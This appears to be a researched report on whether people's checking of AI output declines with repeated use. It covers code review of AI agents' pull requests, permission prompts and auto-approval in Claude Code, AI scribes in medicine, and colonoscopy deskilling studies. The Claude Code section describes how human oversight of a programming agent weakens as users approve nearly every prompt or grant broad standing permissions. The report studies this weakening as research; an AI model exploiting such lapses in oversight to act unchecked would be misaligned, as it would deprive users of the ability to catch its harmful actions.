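A trial that followed trainees for years would need a comparison group that stayed off AI throughout. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. They made the instructions stricter for the second pilot, and about 25% still used it.

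## Usage records: how checking changes over months

Researchers can study ordinary AI use without keeping anyone away from AI, because many tools log what their users accept, edit and reject. These logs can show whether people accept more as they gain experience, but they seldom show whether the AI was right.

### Code reviewers who approve more over time

The most direct evidence comes from programming. When an AI agent finishes a change to a software project, it submits the change as a pull request, and a person usually reviews the code before it becomes part of the project. The reviewer can approve the change, ask for corrections or only leave comments. Many projects do this in public on GitHub, a website that hosts code, so researchers can see what each reviewer decided and when.

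Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Habituation at the Gate* to test whether people become more lenient towards AI agents' work as they review more of it. The records cover seven months of 2025 and agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. Of the 2,494 reviewers, the study included the 400 who had reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests. This group had submitted 11,429 reviews.

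The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of the earlier reviews and 36.8% of the later ones. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest. The individual figures are rough because the median reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, so one extra approval in the later half would raise that person's rate by at least 11 points. But across 400 people, the rise is too consistent to be due to chance.

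Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time. In this table, the share of comment-only reviews is 100% minus the shares of the other two outcomes.

| | Reviewers' first tenth of reviews | Reviewers' last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
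| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

With experience, reviewers approved more and wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. But the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think that pull requests waited longer in a queue and that reviewers spent less time reading each one. The records contain no reading times, so this is a guess. The measured time also starts when the pull request opens, so a second review of the same code would count as a long wait even if the reviewer had responded promptly the first time.

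They conclude that the pattern fits "reflexive habituation under growing workload" better than a sensible adjustment to good code.

### Leniency, time and easier code

To test whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agent-written code 30.7% of the time and human-written code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agent-written code was about ten points higher. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human-written code.

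General leniency is an unlikely explanation because it would have raised both rates. The comparison doesn't follow the same reviewers over time, since only 26 of them reviewed enough of the agents' work in both periods. The human-written code may also have changed. If agents took over the simple fixes, people would have been left with the harder changes, and reviewers could have approved fewer of those without changing their standards.

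Alternatively, something about the later months, such as better agents, may have raised approvals among new and experienced reviewers alike. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Approval increased with experience for 65% of reviewers but with later dates for only 46%, so the researchers attribute the overall rise to experience.

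This separation is weaker than it sounds, because a person's experience and the date always increase together. The model can separate them only to the extent that people review at an uneven pace, and 17 reviews are very few for that. The average effects, 0.11 for experience and −0.007 for the date, are hard to compare because the first is apparently per review and the second per day. Over 100 days, −0.007 a day would add up to −0.7, enough to halve the odds of approval. Steadily improving agents would have the opposite effect, so the model probably could not reliably separate experience from the date.

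The agents' pull requests didn't get shorter, which is some evidence that they didn't get easier. Among the 108 people who reviewed work from at least two agents, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. It fell for Cursor, but that figure is based on only ten reviewers. The rises should have differed more if one company had greatly improved its product. However, all four companies updated their agents during 2025, so the agents may have improved together. In the full sample, only the rise for Copilot (9.1 points) was clearly distinguishable from zero.

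### Carelessness or better code?

The study's most serious gap is that it has no measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Without one, a rise in approvals could reflect either better code or less careful checking. Suppose that reviewers begin by approving every sound pull request and 10% of the flawed ones. An approval rate of 30.1% then means that about 22% of the pull requests are sound. Approval could rise to 36.8% because the agents improve and 30% of their pull requests are now sound, or because the agents stay the same and reviewers now approve 19% of the flawed ones.

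Yu and colleagues use the reviewers' comments to decide between these explanations. They argue that if reviewers were only responding to better code, they would approve more of it but inspect it as thoroughly as before. But reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to show a larger drop in comments (correlation −0.56), while those whose approval rates stayed about the same wrote as many comments as before.

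But reviewers have less to write when they approve. They have to explain any corrections they ask for, while an approval can be a single click after an hour of careful reading. Suppose that, regardless of effort, approvals carry no comments on specific lines and each of the other reviews carries 1.4. With the approval rates in the table, the average would fall from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, which is nearly all of the fall to 0.79 that the researchers found. If approvals carry half a comment each, the change in approvals would still account for about half of the fall. The correlation has the same problem. A better test would look only at approvals, to see whether reviewers comment less on the code they accept, but Yu and colleagues don't report this.

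Approvals could also rise with experience because developers learn to get better code from the same agent. A developer often reviews code that she asked the agent to write, and after 20 attempts she may know which jobs it does well and how to describe them. Like habituation, this would affect only agents' pull requests and would depend on her own experience rather than the date.

Workload is harder to assess. If a growing backlog led reviewers to approve code without checking it carefully, the reviewers whose waiting times grew most should have become more likely to approve it. The link between the two was weak and could be due to chance, but waiting time is a poor measure of workload.

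The study gives good evidence that people approve more of an AI agent's work as they gain experience reviewing it. The evidence that they check less is much weaker, and the evidence that habit is the reason is weaker still.

### A company where the review load doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the missing information about quality, from a single software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study's records span 28 months and cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%.

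The company came close to its goal after ten months, and the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Yu and colleagues worry about this pattern, but their records came from public projects, whereas here it appeared inside a business.

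Yet the code didn't get visibly worse. Developers reverted (undid) merged changes at the same rate as before, and fixes after merging stayed flat too. If reviewers had started letting through twice as many flawed changes and nothing else had been different, both should have risen. So the silent approvals may have been reasonable, because the AI's code was good enough or because the automated reviewers were catching the faults that people used to catch.

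Flat rates are only partly reassuring. If the company merges twice as many changes and the same percentage are faulty, twice as many faulty changes get through. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. And since the company measured its success by merged pull requests, reviewers had a reason to approve changes other than trust or habit.

The study can't isolate the effect of repetition because, as reviewers gained experience with AI-written code, their workload doubled, the AI models improved and automated reviewers took over part of the job. He and colleagues also measured how the company's reviewing changed over time, and didn't track how each reviewer changed as they handled more AI-written pull requests.

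Records of people writing code are also ambiguous. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 developers who used JetBrains programming tools. AI users wrote substantially more code than non-users and deleted significantly more. Some of the deleted code was probably AI output that developers had checked and rejected, but some may have been ordinary rewriting. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), engineers who answered the same questionnaire twice in six months reported a modest shift towards verification.

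### Programmers who stop approving each step

Code reviewers see finished work, but a programmer who runs an agent on her own computer can also check the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can also let it take every action without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval, and they can interrupt it at any time.

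People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise, not a drop in supervision. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run, watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. That interpretation is plausible for programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower or take another form in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

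Interruptions are limited evidence that users were watching. Experienced users didn't interrupt in 91% of turns, and the logs don't record whether they were following along. When Anthropic categorized the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions therefore had little to do with catching mistakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

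Longer turns could also produce more interruptions per turn without closer supervision. Suppose a beginner's turns average ten actions and an experienced user's average 20. If the beginner interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 222, the experienced user interrupts more often per turn but slightly less often per action. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar difference in actions per instruction. Each instruction set off about 12 actions in sessions where the user seemed expert at the task, compared with about five for novices. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, so the figures can't be combined directly.

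The February figures also don't necessarily show that individuals changed. Anthropic grouped sessions by how many the user had already completed. All these users had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before that, and those who remained may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start. Some beginners may also have kept the default setting only because they didn't yet know how to change it.

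Some evidence suggests that users had good reason to trust the agent more. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Across all users, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, and success rates rose. These measures are rough because Claude itself judged from the transcripts whether sessions had succeeded, but they still make it hard to attribute the rise in auto-approval to habit alone.

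### What users approve when Claude asks

Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many people click without reading. It might, but the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests users should have refused. If three commands in 100 were unwanted and users refused only those three, they would also approve 97%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The company was also announcing a feature that replaces these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in presenting the prompts as ineffective.

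The difference in rejection rates between plans and commands is more informative. Users who reject 39% of plans aren't approving everything Claude proposes. They seem to focus on the decisions where they can contribute most, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Even so, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake. They may also read a plan carefully and approve it without noticing a harmful command inside it.

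Many people have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets Claude run certain commands without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A rule can be sensible when a user writes it, but it remains in force when she moves to a riskier project. Because she sees fewer prompts, she also loses evidence about how often the agent goes wrong, like the paralegal who stops reading summaries.

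### Doctors and AI-drafted notes

Outside software development, the longest records come from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The doctor can edit the draft before signing it, so the amount of editing is a crude indication of checking. A doctor may read every line and find nothing to change, or reword a sentence without comparing it with what the patient said.

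Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, followed 1,868 physicians in an American hospital network as they gained access to an AI scribe called Abridge. The paper gives two accounts of how physicians' editing changed. In one, they left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged from the start, and this share stayed broadly stable. In the other, the share was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months than in a physician's first month of access, and 10.8 points higher after six to 12 months.

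The second account can't be taken literally. For primary care physicians, the estimated rise after six to 12 months is 30.5 points. If they began at about 80%, as the paper's graphs indicate, they would be accepting more than 100% of the text. The calculation probably counts some months before physicians had the scribe as zero acceptance, which would make acceptance seem to grow as more of them started using it. The stable share is therefore the better guide, and it doesn't show physicians editing less over time.

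Even a real rise could have more than one explanation. Aslim and colleagues suggest that physicians learn to give the scribe more information, for instance by recording more of the consultation. Better recordings would produce better drafts that need fewer corrections. The acceptance figure also covers only the notes that physicians kept, and in the paper's data they kept the AI's note in just 29% of sessions. If they threw away the worst drafts, the ones they kept would need little editing.

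Abridge lets a physician select any part of a note and see the matching passage of the transcript. How often physicians do this would measure checking much better than how many words they change, but the paper doesn't report it. It also doesn't measure whether the signed notes were accurate.

Clinicians in a group of 14 emergency departments spent about as long editing AI notes as their own. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of note for 164 clinicians who wrote both. The median editing time was 19.2 minutes with the AI scribe and 18.4 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI note, so they presumably spent some of the time reading. However, the timer stopped after a minute without a keystroke or mouse movement,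 so it would have missed long stretches of quiet reading.

These clinicians chose when to use the scribe, and during the main study a typical user used it for 16% of notes. About a year after the rollout, 77% of active users used it for more than 40% of their notes. They may have learned which patients it suits, or grown used to it. Kashiouris and colleagues don't report whether editing time changed as use grew, which might have helped distinguish these explanations.

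Other studies measured how much clinicians edited AI drafts, but not how this changed over time. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), four of 207 clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged, while 28 edited very heavily. With differences this large, a hospital's average amount of editing could fall sharply if light editors started using the scribe more, even if nobody's habits had changed. Ruling this out requires tracking each clinician separately.

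### Drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and staff have rejected much of what it writes. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases. In more than half of these, they discarded nearly all of its text, so only about a quarter of all replies contained a substantial part of the draft. Starting from a draft saved no time overall.

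Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and gastroenterologists 30%, although every department used the same instructions for the AI. The researchers think the drafts suited some specialties' questions better than others. If so, clinicians were judging whether the drafts were useful, which is closer to calibrated reliance than to habit.

In an American study, healthcare providers started from the AI's draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one, and this share rose modestly as the system's instructions improved, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Providers had good reason to use better drafts more often, though growing familiarity could also have contributed to the rise. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real-world trials seldom used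 the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. These tools may have been too new and too unreliable for clinicians to get into the habit of accepting their drafts.

### Applying the tests for habituation

A calibrated user should check more when the stakes are high, start checking again after finding an error, and focus her checks on the outputs most likely to be wrong. The records give only partial evidence on whether users do any of these things.

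The closest evidence on stakes and risk comes from Anthropic's business customers, who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people check complex work less. Anthropic points out that nobody can practically approve each of the hundreds of steps in a long task, and a person may still inspect the result afterwards. In Claude Code, users interrupted more often on complex tasks. Complex tasks also aren't necessarily dangerous. Researchers could test whether code reviewers respond to stakes by comparing reviews of changes to a login system with reviews of changes to a help page, which Yu and colleagues' records might allow.

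The same kind of record could show whether checking recovers. GitHub keeps the date of every revert, so researchers could find reviewers who approved an agent's change that someone later reverted. They could then see whether those reviewers commented more in the weeks after the revert. If their comments didn't increase, that would be much stronger evidence of habit than a gradual rise in approvals. None of these studies reports such an analysis.

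Researchers cannot run two other tests with logs alone. To test whether checking falls even when users have gained no new evidence, they need to know which approvals followed a real check. To test whether users check more once they learn the tool's true error rate, they need to tell users that rate.

Experienced programmers could provide the missing measure of quality by re-reviewing a random sample of the pull requests that Yu and colleagues' reviewers approved, without knowing which were early and which were late. In the earlier example, about 26% of the approved pull requests were flawed at the start. That share would have risen to about 39% if the reviewers had become careless, or fallen to about 19% if the agents had improved and the reviewers were as careful as before. A rise could be due to either repetition or overwork, and to tell which, the researchers would need reviewers whose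 workload had stayed the same.

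## Experienced doctors before and after AI: the colonoscopy studies

Colonoscopy clinics routinely record how often doctors find a precancerous growth. This comes closer to measuring misses than code review records do, since those show what reviewers approved but not the faults they missed. If the patients stay similar, that rate should stay about the same from month to month, so a fall on days without AI could mean that working with AI has made doctors worse at working without it. A study in Poland found such a fall in 2025, but a larger trial in Norway found no significant change in 2026.

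### What the doctor looks for

An endoscopist examines the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube. In a colonoscopy, she pushes the tube to the far end of the large intestine, then inspects the lining as she slowly pulls the tube back out. She looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas helps prevent cancer. Some polyps are tiny or hidden behind a fold, so she has to bring the whole lining into view and recognise any polyps that appear on the screen.

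Computer-aided detection (CADe) analyses the colonoscopy video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one. The software can't mark a polyp that never appears on camera.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 36.7% without it. Results in everyday practice have been less impressive. Zhou's hospital tried CADe for three months, saw no significant difference and did not keep it.

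### Unaided detection at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced CADe between late November and mid-December 2021. The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, and from then on the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors had AI only on some days.

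The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the change. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Their unaided ADR fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did.

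The fall was very uneven across the clinics. The later figures in this table follow from the totals in the paper.

| Clinic | Unaided ADR before AI | Unaided ADR after AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

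Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That might explain why rates fell further at these clinics than at the others, but it doesn't explain the overall fall well, because rates at the clinics that started low should then have risen.

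The fall was also concentrated among a few doctors. The five women's ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the 39 missing detections. Nobody has offered a good reason why AI should affect women more, and a result that depends so heavily on five people is weaker evidence about endoscopists in general than a sample of 1,443 examinations would normally provide.

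### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so we can't tell how much detection would have changed anyway. That winter was also unusual for Polish clinics, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of 2022, starting on 1 January. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI.

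Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the figures leave out screening examinations. If diagnostic patients replaced screening patients, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

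A change in the patients could matter more. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would lower the ADR, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, although they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They did not know why 35.1% of the earlier patients and 39.8% of the later ones had the examination. Zhou thinks some difference between the groups probably remains after the adjustment.

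She also points out that the paper doesn't describe in detail how patients entered the study. The clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the earlier period. Counts this similar would be surprising if each clinic had supplied every eligible case from the same three months. If each clinic instead stopped at about 200, the rise from 795 to 1,382 would be weak evidence about workload.

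Budzyń and colleagues deliberately chose a short period because, they argue, such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But as Osmani noted, the same reasoning makes it surprising that AI could have damaged their skill so quickly.

The study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, was 0.062 per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after it. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. But these numbers are too small to rule out a decline, and the confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes a fall of nearly half. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number found was also nearly the same, at 1.91 before and 1.92 after. This average should have fallen somewhat if doctors had been overlooking more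 adenomas, but it could easily have stayed the same if fewer patients had any. This estimate is also too imprecise to establish whether doctors overlooked more adenomas.

### Detection was low with AI as well

After the change, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI (186 of 734). This was higher than their unaided rate over the same months, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before the clinics had AI. The difference from the earlier rate could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, a gain that would have taken these doctors' ADR from 28.4% to about 34%.

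If the doctors had only become less careful on days without AI, their rate on AI days should have stayed at 28.4% or risen. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In that case, the unaided rate of 22.4% would be normal for those patients, and a gain of a fifth from AI would bring it to about 27%, close to the actual 25.3% with AI.

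Alternatively, the doctors may have started inspecting the lining less thoroughly every day, leaving parts of it out of view, where CADe could not help. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but the first could be true even if AI had no effect on the doctors.

Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of CADe, because the doctors who performed the unaided examinations also used AI and may have performed worse without it than they once did. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

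### The letters and the authors' reply

Some correspondents accepted the finding but disputed what it meant. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with almost the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors had reallocated their skill. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the folds that can hide polyps.

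The study contains little sign of this, though it may well happen. Better exposure of the lining should have revealed more adenomas, but the doctors found fewer with or without AI. To support the idea, researchers would need to show that some other part of the examination had improved.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They raised the issue of sessile serrated lesions, which the study's ADR did not count. These flat growths can also lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions, which take more mental effort to find. When Kyle Lam asked about less experienced endoscopists, they answered that the evidence was still scarce.

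The reply describes the study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, and calls for trials to establish whether the effect is "genuine". It also refers to reduced detection "once AI was withdrawn", but the clinics had not withdrawn it. The doctors still used it on other days, which matters for the comparison with Norway.

News coverage was sometimes more confident. Lenharo wrote in June 2026 that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", but also quoted Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, as saying that more studies were needed. Lenharo didn't mention the Norwegian trial, which Mori also co-wrote and which was published two weeks before the article.

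### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) expected that using AI would make doctors better at working without it. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three outpatient clinics worked without computer-aided detection (CADe), then with it, then without it again. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The analysis covered 5,013 examinations.

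The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, instead of the ADR. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp. The table shows the results for the six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the seven less experienced ones, who had done between 100 and 1,000.

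| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal compared with before CADe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

CADe helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but neither group's unaided detection changed significantly afterwards. For the less experienced group, the odds ratio, which accounts for differences between doctors, is close to 1. The group seems to have kept more than half of its gain, ending at 36.3%, because three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Those three had found relatively few polyps from the start, so doing fewer examinations raised the group's average.

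This group's first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Beginners usually improve over such a period, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss caused by AI. Like the Polish study, the trial had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout.

The experienced doctors' detection rate was 1.1 points lower after they stopped using CADe. A change in their patients probably explains at least part of this drop, and the odds ratio doesn't adjust for it. The share of patients who came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. These doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about half of their surveillance patients, compared with about a quarter of those who came because of symptoms. By a rough calculation, changes in patients' reasons for coming would alone have lowered detection by about 0.6 points. Gaps in the Polish records of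 those reasons could therefore matter a good deal.

Detection fell for three of the six experienced doctors and rose for the other three. One doctor's rate nearly doubled, from 14.3% to 27.7%, but the later figure is based on only 47 examinations. In a group this small, one unusual result can change the overall result. Without this doctor, the group's rate would have fallen from 29.6% to 27.2%.

### Why the two results may differ

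The table compares the Polish study with the experienced group in Norway.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Software | ENDO-AID | GI Genius |
| Pattern of AI use | On some days and off on others | On for a whole phase, then removed |
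| When researchers measured unaided work | While doctors still used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The confidence intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who starts with a detection rate of about 28%, that means a loss of roughly two to five percentage points, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss. The difference between the two studies' odds ratios is also slightly too small to rule out chance.

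The Norwegian trial had a good chance of detecting a fall as big as the Polish one. With about 1,050 examinations in each phase, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop of five and a half points among the experienced doctors, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a drop of three points. So the trial is decent evidence against a large lasting loss, but weak evidence against a small one.

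The different measures could also explain part of the gap. In one of the trials that Sánchez reviewed, CADe mainly helped doctors find more adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including many of 5 mm or less. If doctors come to depend on AI to find the smallest growths, the Polish ADR would reflect the loss in unaided detection, but the Norwegian measure would leave out much of it. This loss would also matter less to patients, since tiny polyps seldom become dangerous.

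The Norwegian measure relies on doctors judging a polyp's size by eye, so a doctor who starts calling 4 mm polyps 5 mm would seem to have become better at finding them. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that the less experienced doctors overestimated sizes, which may partly explain why they found more polyps than the experienced group in every phase.

The choice of software is probably less important, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison of several manufacturers' systems that found only minor differences. But in Norway, CADe didn't improve the experienced doctors' detection even while it was on. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing, and the researchers think experienced doctors may have been less keen to use a tool meant to improve their work. Doctors who paid little attention to the software were less likely to become dependent on it.

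Pedersen and colleagues give most weight to the pattern of AI use. They suggest that detection may worsen while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once the AI is removed. This would explain why the two studies' results differ, though a Japanese study of doctors who kept alternating provides some evidence against it.

### Three years of switching in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre that had installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed the 4,712 colonoscopies in the analysis, half with CADe and half without. The researchers tracked detection in each group from January 2021 to December 2023.

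In the unaided examinations, doctors who had started with an ADR of at least 25% improved over time, while the others showed no significant change. These doctors switched between working with and without AI for three years, far longer than the Polish doctors, with no sign of a decline. This suggests that switching doesn't harm unaided performance everywhere, if it does so at all.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, goes too far in calling this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use of CADe doesn't deskill endoscopists. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and this improvement could have hidden some harm from AI. The editorial notes that the study took place at one centre and its team included developers of the software. It also reports that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among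 less experienced endoscopists, but every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

The Japanese results also started an argument about whether the ADR measures the right thing. Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors had found more invasive cancers without CADe than with it, and suggested that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it, and attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. The cancers averaged about 20 mm across, so doctors were unlikely to need software to see them.

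For adenomas with severely abnormal cells, the reply gives rates of 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it. But the counts were 79 and 72 in groups of equal size, so these are probably percentages of the growths found, not of the patients examined. The dispute is about how doctors perform while AI is on, but it is also a reason not to treat a stable ADR as proof that nothing important has changed.

### Other specialties

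Radiologists and pathologists also use AI to find abnormalities in images, but no comparable study seems to have measured how experienced specialists in either field perform unaided before and after a period of routine use. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for research on clinicians in any specialty, including studies of their unassisted performance after exposure to AI. Of the nine studies he appraised in detail, only the Polish one measured this. He chose his sources selectively and did not include the Norwegian trial, so his search could have missed others.

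The mammography experiments described earlier measured how readers performed while they could see an AI's advice, so they don't fill this gap. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a second Polish study, is about doctors who had AI while they were learning. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori compare their result with pilots' loss of manual flying skill.

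### Lost skill or lower effort

Even if AI did cause the fall in Poland, the doctors may not have lost any skill. An endoscopist who is used to seeing a box around each polyp might look around the screen less when the boxes are missing, but still recognise an adenoma as well as ever if she looked at it. Her unaided performance would be worse, and her patients would be at greater risk, because she was putting less effort into searching.

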